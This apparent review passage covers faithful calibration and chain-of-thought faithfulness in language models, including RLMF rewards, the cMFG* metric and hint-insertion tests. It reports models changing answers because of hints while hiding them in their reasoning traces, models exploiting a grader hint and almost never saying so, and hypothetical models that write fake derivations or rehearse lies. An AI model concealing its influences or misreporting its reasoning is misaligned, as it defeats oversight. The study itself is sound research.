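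Because the rewriting happens after the model has answered, accuracy and B should stay the same as long as the second model changes only the hedges. The method can also start from resampling agreement. If 13 of 20 replies gave 1961, the software would represent the model's confidence as Beta(13,7), with a mean of 0.65. Without the Platt step, it would then look for hedges that convey 0.65, so its target would be B. An evaluator could therefore rewrite the same answers with and without that step and compare both versions with B and Y. Any difference between them in faithfulness or calibration would come from S.

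### A reward that includes both targets

Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, or RLMF, trains a model to state a number from 0 to 1 after each sentence. Its main target is B, but its reward also includes a comparison with the truth. For a reply with one sentence, leaving out the points for correct formatting, the reward is

$$R = 12\big[1-(S-B)^2\big] + \big[1-(S-Y)^2\big] + Y$$

The weights make the second target much less important than the first. Suppose B is 0.9 but such answers are right only 80 percent of the time. The stated confidence with the highest expected reward is

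$$s = \frac{12 \times 0.9 + 0.8}{13} \approx 0.892$$

The truth has changed the ideal statement by less than 0.01. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the truth term lowered the faithfulness score only from 0.65 to 0.62.

The training software generates 32 replies to each question and calculates an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's average. Replies with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative ones less likely. RLMF also asks the model how confident it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. It compares this prediction, F_pred, with F_gold, the share of sentences for which S is within 0.10 of B:

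$$Z = 1 - (F_\text{pred} - F_\text{gold})^2$$

If a reply's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the software multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. A model that predicted its faithfulness perfectly would get double the usual credit for the excess.

The table applies this to four invented replies about Obama's birth year, with B = 0.65 for 1961 and 0.20 for 1962. For simplicity, the four replies are the whole group.

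| Reply | Faithfulness reward | Other rewards | F_pred | Ordinary advantage | RLMF advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, stated at 0.65 | 12.00 | 1.88 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 1961, stated at 0.65 | 12.00 | 1.88 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 1961, stated at 1.00 | 10.53 | 2.00 | any | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| 1962, stated at 0.20 | 12.00 | 0.96 | 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the faithfulness reward exceeds the average of 11.63 by 0.37. A Z of 0.99 raises this excess to 0.73, and the other rewards are 0.20 above average, for a total of 0.93. The second reply is identical but gets less credit because the model wrongly predicted that it would be unfaithful. The third reply is correct and certain, yet it has the lowest advantage. The fourth is wrong but faithful, and the scaling turns its negative advantage slightly positive.

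The reward can also move B towards S. When stated with certainty, 1961 earns a faithfulness reward of 10.53 and 1962 earns 4.32, because 1961 is the more common answer. The other two terms are worth at most 2 points together, so they can't offset the difference of 6.21. Training would therefore favour 1961 even if it were wrong, and the model would become more consistent without expressing more of its uncertainty. A penalty for straying from the original model limits this effect but doesn't remove the incentive.

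### What the combined reward achieved

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models on 2,000 PopQA questions, half of them the questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and half those on which it rated its faithfulness lowest. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The table shows the average results for the two largest models. Its Brier scores compare B, not S, with Y.

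| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of B | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

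RLMF produced the highest faithfulness scores for both models. In a separate step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the numbers with hedges, and the scores were similar, at 0.82 and 0.83. Three graduate students preferred the hedged replies to FUT's at least 95 percent of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability.

The paper's claim that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by "up to 63%" comes from Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.51 with standard reinforcement learning and 0.83 with RLMF. But 0.51 is lower than the original model's score, so standard reinforcement learning had failed on this model. The researchers say that the model often produced gibberish after standard reinforcement learning, which may have lowered its score. The gain was about 9 percent for each of the other three models.

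It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model's self-assessments. Multiplying by 1 + Z gives faithful replies more weight even when the self-assessment is poor. The researchers tried other formulas for Z and other numbers in place of the 1, but didn't try giving every above-average reply the same multiplier. A uniform multiplier would have separated the effect of self-assessment from the effect of rewarding faithful replies more.

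The claim that the method generalises from one training dataset also needs qualifying. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,800 examples drawn from all ten evaluation datasets, in which each sentence was labelled with its agreement rate. They did this to teach the output format, but the examples also showed the model what confidence to state on each kind of question. Without this step, Llama still scored about 0.81, but Qwen3-8B scored only about 0.69.

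The faithfulness scores in the table use a revised measure, cMFG\*, which avoids empty groups. The researchers describe filling such groups with 0.5 in the original measure. cMFG\* divides the answers into ten groups of equal size and weights each group by the range of B it covers. The revision changes the scores of some newer models. With a metacognitive prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.54 on the original measure and 0.70 on the revised one. GPT-5 scored 0.51 and 0.61.

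But cMFG\* doesn't remove the advantage of constant hedging. If a model's B is spread evenly over a range of width w, it can score 1 − w/4 by always stating the middle of that range. That is 0.75 for a range from 0 to 1 and 0.90 for a range from 0.6 to 1. A score of 0.83 is therefore impressive only if B varies widely.

More detailed results for Llama suggest that training did more than find a good constant. They come from the version trained without Z and show its faithfulness at different levels of B:

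| Intrinsic confidence | PopQA | MMLU (academic subjects) | Stating 0.5 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

A model that always stated the same confidence could score at most about 1.1 in the top and bottom groups combined. This model scored 1.61 on PopQA and 1.57 on MMLU, so it must have stated much higher confidence when its answers were more consistent. It still tended to be far off on MMLU when B was low.

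### Which quantity moved

Eikema and colleagues' trivia results are the clearest case in which S changed and B mostly didn't. The model started out sounding certain about answers that were mostly wrong, so the results show that the two kinds of calibration can improve together, but they don't show that one can change without the other.

The RLMF results are harder to interpret because the answers also changed. Llama's accuracy rose from 31 to 41 percent, and the Brier score of B changed too. Without a comparison of answer distributions like the one for FUT, we can't tell how much the gap narrowed because S changed and how much because B did. The claim that RLMF preserves factual calibration is also based on these Brier scores, which don't take into account what the model states.

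The one sign that the two properties can separate comes from Llama, where adding Z raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened the Brier score of B from 0.20 to 0.26, with accuracy almost unchanged. The model's statements matched its agreement rates better, but those rates predicted correctness less well. Measuring faithfulness alone would have missed this decline. The stated numbers may also have become less accurate, but showing that would require the Brier score of S, which the experiment does not report.

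## Judging a reasoning trace instead of an answer

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, and readers often take the trace as evidence of careful thought. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for Obama's birth year, and the prompt adds that a professor thinks it is 1962. The model answers 1962, after this trace:

> Obama was 47 when he took office in January 2009. So he was born in 1961 or 1962. I think his birthday is in early January, so it must be 1962.

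An evaluator of faithful calibration checks whether "I think" matches the model's intrinsic confidence in that step, while an evaluator of reasoning faithfulness checks whether the model chose 1962 because of this arithmetic or because of the professor. A trace can pass either check and fail the other, so each needs its own experiments.

### Estimating confidence one step at a time

Resampling complete replies doesn't work well for a step in the middle of a trace, because another attempt may take a different route and contain nothing to compare with that step. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, by Gani, Meskin and colleagues, instead gives the model the question and all the steps before the one being scored, then samples ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small judge model decides whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and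 B is the share that are. To save computation, the researchers scored at most 20 steps per trace.

This B has a narrower meaning than agreement among complete replies. Suppose the model recalls Obama's age as 47 in 65 percent of attempts and, given that age, always completes the trace the same way. B is then 0.65 for the first step and 1 for the other two, an average of 0.88. But a fresh attempt would reproduce the whole trace only 65 percent of the time.

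This B can be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, since a short, simple mistake can be easier to repeat than a long, correct argument. One of the study's examples asked where a character in a story would look for a logbook. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave a wrong answer after three steps, with an average B of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, took 147 steps to reach the right answer, with an average B of 0.54.

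Gani and colleagues also used two estimators that need access to the model's internals. DeepConf measures how concentrated the probabilities of the possible next tokens are. Recurrent Confidence Chain, or RCC, combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states (the activations in its last layer) and carries confidence over from one step to the next:

$$p_i = 0.4\,q_i + 0.6\,p_{i-1}$$

Here q is the confidence calculated from the current step, and p is the running value used as B. If p was 0.9 and the next step has q = 0.4, p falls only to 0.70. A model that hedged that step at exactly 0.4 would therefore have a gap of 0.30.

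To measure S, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the wording of each whole step. Its scores for short hedged answers correlated with human ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the judge that Liu and colleagues had used. The researchers don't report a similar test on reasoning steps, which contain many sentences unlike those in ordinary answers. One example in Gemini's instructions gives a score of 0.011 to a pair of questions beginning "Are you open to changing your view?" If Gemini follows this example, it would also give "Could it be 1962?" a score near zero. But a question makes no claim, so the model has no level of confidence in it that the wording could match.

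### Wording follows some estimates better than others

The study covers seven models and five datasets of competition mathematics, expert-level questions, law and story puzzles. Its main results are for DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, which it tested on all five datasets. The table shows the average rank correlation between S and B across steps, along with each model's average faithfulness score, cMFG\*.

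| Estimator of B | Rank correlation with S | cMFG\*, DeepSeek-R1-8B | cMFG\*, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.445 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| RCC | 0.210 | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Resampling from a fixed prefix | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

The models' wording correlates moderately with DeepConf and only weakly with the other two estimates. Resampling with ten continuations gives a noisy estimate, so its true correlation with the wording is probably somewhat higher than 0.163. The DeepConf correlation may be too high, because DeepConf is calculated from how predictable the words are and S from how they sound, and the model's writing style could affect both.

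Comparing averages would have hidden most of the mismatch. On competition mathematics, QwQ's average S was 0.753 and its average B from resampling was 0.787, a difference of only 0.03. Its cMFG\* was 0.665, which implies a typical gap of about a third at each step. The model's wording was too confident at some steps and not confident enough at others, and these errors cancelled in the averages.

The faithfulness score of a single trace can also depend on the choice of estimator. In one legal example, QwQ assessed whether a sentence overruled an earlier court decision, and the wording of its steps had an average S of 0.565. The score was 0.87 with DeepConf, 0.75 with RCC and 0.62 with resampling.

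### Why a model that rarely hedges scored 0.914

A trace gets a faithfulness score in the same way as a reply, with steps in place of claims. To combine the traces, cMFG\* groups them by average B and weights each group by the range it covers:

$$\text{cMFG}^* = \frac{\sum_j w_j \bar{F}_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The barred F is the average score of the traces in group j, and w_j is the width of the group's range. Suppose there are only two groups, one covering B from 0.6 to 0.8 with an average score of 0.7, and the other covering B from 0.8 to 0.9 with an average score of 0.9. The result is (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9)/0.3 ≈ 0.77.

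The weighting suits reasoning traces because their average B tends to stay within a narrow range, which would leave many of the original cMFG's groups empty. But the weighting is sensitive to outliers. If one trace in the lower group had a B of 0.1, that group would cover 0.1 to 0.8, and its share of the total weight would rise from 67 to 88 percent.

As with the RLMF scores, a high cMFG\* means little if B hardly varies. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model included for comparison, had the highest cMFG\* in the study, 0.914. On competition mathematics, its average S was 0.974 and its average B, estimated with RCC, was 0.943. A model that sounded certain at every step would score 0.925 if its B were constant within each trace and spread evenly from 0.85 to 1 across traces. The original cMFG, with empty groups filled at 0.5, would give this hypothetical model about 0.58. Qwen's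 score therefore shows that its wording was usually close to a B that was usually high, but not that it would have hedged if its confidence had been lower.

### Turning log-probabilities into confidence

DeepConf adds a difficulty of its own, because its raw score isn't a probability. At each position in the text, it takes the five most probable next tokens and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The result is high when one token is far more probable than the other four. Gani and colleagues average it over the tokens in a step, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1:

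$$B = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{8}\cdot\text{average of}\left[-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\ln P_j\right]\right)$$

The table applies this to steps in which every token has the same five probabilities.

| Probabilities of the top five tokens | Raw score | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 3.07 | 0.38 |
| 0.99, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 | 4.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.9998, and about 0.000045 for each of the others | 8.01 | 1.00 |

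A model that gives its preferred word a probability of 0.9 every time gets a B of 0.38. B can't fall below 0.20, because five probabilities that add up to at most 1 always have a raw score of at least 1.61. A step worded as a complete guess (S = 0) would therefore never count as fully faithful.

The researchers chose 8 after looking at the range of raw scores in preliminary experiments. This choice affects the gap between S and B. For a raw score of 6.4, dividing by 8 gives B = 0.80, and dividing by 10 gives 0.64. A step with S = 0.80 is perfectly faithful in the first case and 16 points too confident in the second, although neither the model nor its text has changed. Rank correlation avoids this problem because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order, apart from ties at the cap. The 0.445 in the earlier table is therefore better evidence than the cMFG\* of 0.784, and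 DeepConf's top cMFG\* doesn't show that models express token-level confidence especially well.

The scale also affects which way a model appears to err. B was higher than S in 65 percent of cases with RCC and 54 percent with DeepConf, which would mean that traces usually sound too cautious. With resampling, the two directions were almost equally common, at 46 and 45 percent.

### What training on reasoning traces changed

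To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions of the same models that other researchers had fine-tuned on long mathematics and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

| | S | B (RCC) | B (DeepConf) | cMFG\* (RCC) | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 800 |
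| After training on traces | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 800 |
| After training on traces | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.642 | 8,100 |

Llama's wording became much less decisive, while both estimates of its confidence rose slightly. The researchers conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful. They describe the new traces as full of hesitation, self-questioning and corrections.

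This reading is plausible, but the two estimators may have missed real doubt. Both rely on token probabilities, which measure how predictable the wording is. "Wait, I'm not sure about that" is a predictable sentence for a model trained on thousands of similar ones, so it can get a high B even if the model would give a different answer on the next attempt. Resampling would be a better check, but the comparison doesn't include it. Some of the fall in S may also come from questions that make no claim.

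Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect either. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B are reasoning models built on the same base model. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, Qwen3-8B had a DeepConf score of 0.546 and DeepSeek-R1-8B had 0.785. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces made DeepSeek-R1-8B sound more decisive and lowered its token-level confidence, which brought S and B closer together.

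A short request to express uncertainty and the metacognitive instructions that had worked best for ordinary models in *MetaFaith* both left the scores almost unchanged. For the two main models, no dataset average moved by more than 0.033 from its value under the ordinary prompt, with any estimator. Accuracy sometimes rose considerably, for example from 63 to 77 percent for DeepSeek-R1-8B on competition mathematics. The prompts seem to have affected how well the model solved problems more than how it worded its doubts.

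### Better calibrated answers from the same kind of model

These results seem hard to reconcile with those in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025). Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four base models on six datasets. They report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. The two were about equally accurate, so the difference didn't come from better answers.

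The count leaves out one exception in the full tables, where the reasoning model's ECE was 0.105 and the ordinary model's was 0.094. The main tables also give QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, two of the six models, identical results on every dataset, presumably because of a copying error. Neither problem changes the overall finding, since the other models show the same pattern.

The two studies don't conflict, because they measured different things:

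| | Gani and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of S | The wording of each step, scored by a judge | A range the model picks for its final answer, such as "likely (0.6–0.7)" |
| Compared with | B for the same step | Whether the final answer is right |
| Type of calibration | Faithful | Classical |

A model could write a trace full of doubts that don't match its step-by-step confidence, yet still be right 65 percent of the time when it states 65 percent confidence in its final answer. Testing whether the final percentages are faithful would require comparing them with agreement among complete replies, which neither study did.

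Yoon and colleagues did test whether the doubts in the trace influence the final number. They had GPT-4.1 edit the Qwen model's traces, then asked the model for an answer and a confidence based on the edited version. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Trace given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Hedges removed | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.734 |
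| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the hedges, the model almost always stated a confidence of about 95 or 65 percent. It became overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Hedges in a trace therefore affect the confidence a model states, and here they mainly reduced overconfidence. Recalibration could make the same correction afterwards, so the confidence stated without hedges was more useful. Removing the detours gave worse results for both calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that considering other answers matters more than expressing uncertainty.

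Reasoning doesn't improve calibration on every kind of question. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two Qwen models on harder material. Training on reasoning traces reduced ECE from 0.752 to 0.240 on competition mathematics, but increased it from 0.623 to 0.702 on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions. Across two factual tests, the reasoning model left 76 questions unanswered, while the ordinary model left 2,492. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only from attempted questions, so part of the ordinary model's advantage may come from which questions it declined.

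Yoon and colleagues note that this reasoning model rarely stated a confidence below 55 percent. It could therefore be well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it was right 73 percent of the time, but not on SimpleQA, where it was right 7 percent of the time.

### What it means for a trace to be faithful

None of these measurements shows why the model gave its answer. The idea of reasoning faithfulness comes from research on explaining models' decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. The paper contrasts this with plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. The trace about Obama's age is plausible whether or not the professor's opinion decided the answer.

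Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people shouldn't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would need to know how the model reached its decision, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Evaluators shouldn't use answer keys either, since a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. Better decisions by users aren't evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system decided.

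They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any readable explanation simplifies what the model did, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two differ. They ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input.

### Inserting a hint

In the most common test, the evaluator supplies a known reason for the model to change its answer. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the evaluator checks whether it mentions the hint in its trace. If a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers and the model mentions it in 12 of those 30 traces, the acknowledgement rate is 40 percent. The Obama trace would count against the model, because the model changed its answer from 1961 to 1962 without mentioning the professor in the trace.

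Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models changed their answers without mentioning these features in their explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in under 2 percent of cases.

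Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, information in the metadata and a way to exploit the grader. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5 percent of the consistency hints and 53.9 percent of those that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

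A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it than one who also sees the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer of one of 12 open models. Only the trace acknowledged the hint in 55.4 percent of these cases, only the answer in 0.5 percent, both in about 32 percent, and neither in 11.8 percent.

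The rates depend heavily on what the evaluator counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A difference of a few points between models from different studies is therefore very weak evidence that the models differ.

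Some answers may also change for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose 15 percent of answers move to the hinted option, but 3 percent would have moved there anyway because the model's answers vary. Omitting the hint would then be accurate in a fifth of the traces counted as influenced. Young set the temperature to 0 to reduce this variation. An evaluator can estimate the remaining variation by asking the questions again without hints.

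### Why checking outcomes can't settle it

Young points out that errors in the answer key, which affect about 6.7 percent of questions in one of the two datasets, do not change the acknowledgement rate. The rate depends on whether the answer changed and whether the trace mentions the hint, and neither depends on which option is correct. This is a practical advantage, but it also means that reasoning faithfulness cannot be checked against an outcome in the way a forecast can be checked against the weather.

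Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions whose prompts contain the correct answer in the metadata. The first works out every answer, while the second copies it and then writes the same derivation the first would have written. Both are always right and state 100 percent confidence, so their ECE and Brier scores are zero. Both also give the same answer whenever an evaluator repeats a question, so S = B = 1 and their faithful calibration is perfect. Only the first model's traces show where its answers came from, but no score calculated from the traces, answers, stated confidence and outcomes can distinguish the two models, because all of these are identical.

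Evaluators can measure classical calibration from outcomes and faithful calibration from repeated answers, but to judge whether reasoning is faithful, they need an experiment on what causes the answer. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help unless they also changed something, for example by putting a wrong answer in the metadata and seeing which model follows it.

### Changing the reasoning, and objections to the tests

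An evaluator can also change the trace instead of the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short traces from Claude models, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. The table compares three tests that Zaman and Srivastava applied to the same small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025).

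| Test | What the evaluator changes | The trace counts as faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a hint that changes the answer | It mentions the hint |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with three dots | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget one step at a time | The answer it gives without a trace changes for at least one step |

At least 80 percent of the traces failed the hint test in every combination of model, dataset and hint. But for Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failed traces that could be tested passed the unlearning test, and up to 60 percent passed the filler test. A Gemma model's traces did better on the filler test and worse on the unlearning test. So whether a trace is "faithful" depends partly on the test, just as a faithfulness score for confidence depends on the estimator of B.

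Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A trace compresses a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it has to omit some influences. In support, they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For n traces that follow the hint, c of which mention it, this is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

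When the hint was a professor's opinion, the Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra traces made little difference for any model when the hint was in the metadata or a visual pattern.

The rise with k is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trace had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. A user who reads one trace would still learn about the hint only 13 percent of the time. The measure also allows more traces rather than longer ones, so it can't show that the model left out the hint for lack of space. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, which counts against that explanation.

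Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis gives the incompleteness argument a better basis by showing that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. In the Obama example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write that Obama's birthday is in early January, and that false step might lead it to 1962. The trace would have helped produce the answer, so it wouldn't be a mere excuse, but it would still hide the fact a reader most needs, that the birthday came from the professor's suggestion. A test of whether the model used its reasoning therefore can't replace a test of whether it disclosed an important influence.

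Tests that alter the trace also have weaknesses. If a model can both recall an answer and work it out, replacing the trace with dots won't change the answer, even if the trace was accurate. If the answer does change, the evaluator learns that the text affected it, but not whether the text described the process correctly.

Even with a reliable acknowledgement rate, a reader needs to know how often hints sway answers to judge how far to trust a particular trace. Suppose models acknowledge 40 percent of the hints that sway them and never mention a hint otherwise. If hints sway 5 percent of answers, about 3 percent of the traces that mention no hint omit one that swayed the answer. If hints sway half of all answers, that share rises to 37.5 percent. In an experiment, the evaluator controls the hints and can count how many answers they change. In ordinary use, nobody knows how often something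 in the prompt has swayed the model, so a trace that mentions no outside influence is only weak evidence that there was none.

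## Whether faithfulness is a new idea and when to require it

Weather forecasters distinguished honest forecasts from accurate ones decades before anyone tested language models for honesty or accuracy. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, named three kinds of goodness. Consistency is how well a forecast (S) matches the forecaster's own judgement (B), quality is how well it matches the weather (Y), and value is how much people benefit from using it.

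A forecast can be good in one way but not in others. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara, which is nearly always right but rarely useful. If missing a storm would have serious consequences, a forecaster may be justified in deliberately predicting too many storms.

Murphy also showed by example that consistency directly affects quality and value. A well-calibrated forecaster who reports 90 percent when she believes 65 percent gets a worse expected Brier score, as calculated earlier. But a forecaster whose beliefs are far too strong could improve her forecasts by reporting less confidence than she has.

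### An old requirement that was hard to check

Brier was already using the word "hedging" for misreported forecasts in 1950. Murphy and Epstein defined it in 1967 as any difference between a forecaster's judgement and her forecast, according to a note on forecast verification by Wilson and Ebert. A forecaster hedges, for example, if she believes the chance of rain is 50 percent but announces 20 percent to improve her score.

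On this definition, a flat statement can be a hedge. A forecaster who has to say either "rain" or "no rain" will almost always overstate her certainty. In research on language models, the word means nearly the opposite. If a model gives 1961 in 13 of 20 replies, writing "1961" without qualification is hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense, while "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is an honest forecast. Faithful calibration is close to the absence of hedging as they defined it.

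Their remedy was a proper scoring rule, which removes the reward for misreporting but can't show whether a particular forecaster misreported.

In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) checked 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in great detail, but wrote that they could say nothing about consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. They added that this is typical. Consistency is the only kind of goodness completely under the forecaster's control, but it is difficult for anyone else to verify.

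### Sincerity and the rehearsed lie

Philosophers of language often treat sincerity as a condition on assertion. A speaker who says that Obama was born in 1961 presents herself as believing it. If she doesn't, she is insincere even though the claim is true. Sincerity applies to one ordinary sentence at a time and doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so it already has two of the features that distinguish faithful from classical calibration.

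Faithful calibration adds degrees to the usual yes-or-no condition that the speaker believes the claim. A person who is 65 percent sure and flatly asserts "1961" isn't clearly lying, but she has overstated her confidence by 35 points, and a faithfulness score measures this gap.

Yona and colleagues describe faithful uncertainty in their 2026 paper as a form of honesty, but the usual way of measuring it misses an important kind of dishonesty. Suppose a witness has rehearsed a false alibi and tells it the same way every time, without hesitation, while believing none of it. If an evaluator estimated her confidence by asking her 20 times, B and S would both be 1, and she would get a perfect score. A model that had learned to repeat a convenient falsehood would also get one, even if its activations represented the claim as false. A probe might detect this mismatch, provided it tracked what the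 model really treats as true.

Many philosophers also think that a speaker needs good grounds for what she asserts, but faithful calibration does not require them. The model trained on conspiracy channels may be perfectly faithful, but it has no good grounds for its certainty.

### Why metacognitive sensitivity is a different measure

Yona and colleagues call a model's awareness of its own uncertainty metacognition, a term from psychology. Psychologists' standard measures of metacognition compare confidence with correctness. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define metacognitive sensitivity as how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Metacognitive sensitivity is another name for discrimination, and AUROC is one way to measure it.

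Fleming and Lau separate a person's ability to monitor her own performance from bias, her general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Someone may rate every answer low because she is shy, and her ratings are then weak evidence of how well she monitors herself. They also separate this ability from efficiency, which adjusts for task difficulty. Without such an adjustment, the same person looks better at monitoring herself on an easy task than on a hard one. Their preferred measure, meta-d′, is the level of task performance at which a perfect self-monitor would produce the confidence ratings the researcher observed. Dividing it by the person's actual performance, d′, gives efficiency. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, efficiency is 70 percent, and 30 percent of the evidence behind her decisions is lost by the time she rates them.

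None of these quantities includes B. Fleming and Lau point out that researchers calculate sensitivity from what is objectively correct rather than from the subject's experience, which they can't observe. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who hallucinates a target, sees it vividly and reports it with high confidence. Her report matches her experience, but the measure counts it as a false alarm. Similarly, a model that is confident in a falsehood and states it confidently loses points for metacognitive sensitivity but not for faithful calibration.

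Papers on language models often use "metacognition" for both calibration and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition in their survey, and they note that many papers apply the word to any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. A claim that a model has better metacognition could mean that its confidence predicts its errors, that its wording matches its consistency, or only that it rereads its answers.

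### What the newer idea adds

Resampling gives an evaluator an estimate of the forecaster's judgement that doesn't come from the forecast itself, which Brooks and Doswell lacked. Counting repeated runs isn't new either. Meteorologists run a weather model many times, and Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* describes work that takes the share of runs in which an event happens as the probability of that event. Forecasters then check this share against the weather. Using the share as a standard that a language model's own words have to meet does seem to be new.

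There is a simple way to relate this standard to the older ones. If "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, as Yona and colleagues propose, then a confident reply is a forecast of the model's next reply. Let A be 1 if the next reply agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation that makes the Brier score proper then gives

$$E\big[(S-A)^2\big] = (S-B)^2 + B(1-B)$$

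The wording can't change the last term, so a model gets the best expected score by stating B. In this sense, faithful calibration is ordinary forecasting of an unusual event. It has one advantage over weather forecasting, because an evaluator can estimate the probability behind a single claim by repeating the question, whereas each day's weather happens only once.

An evaluator who only wants an average for a whole model doesn't need 20 repeats. Two independent repeats per question are enough, because

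$$E\big[(S-A_1)(S-A_2)\big] = (S-B)^2$$

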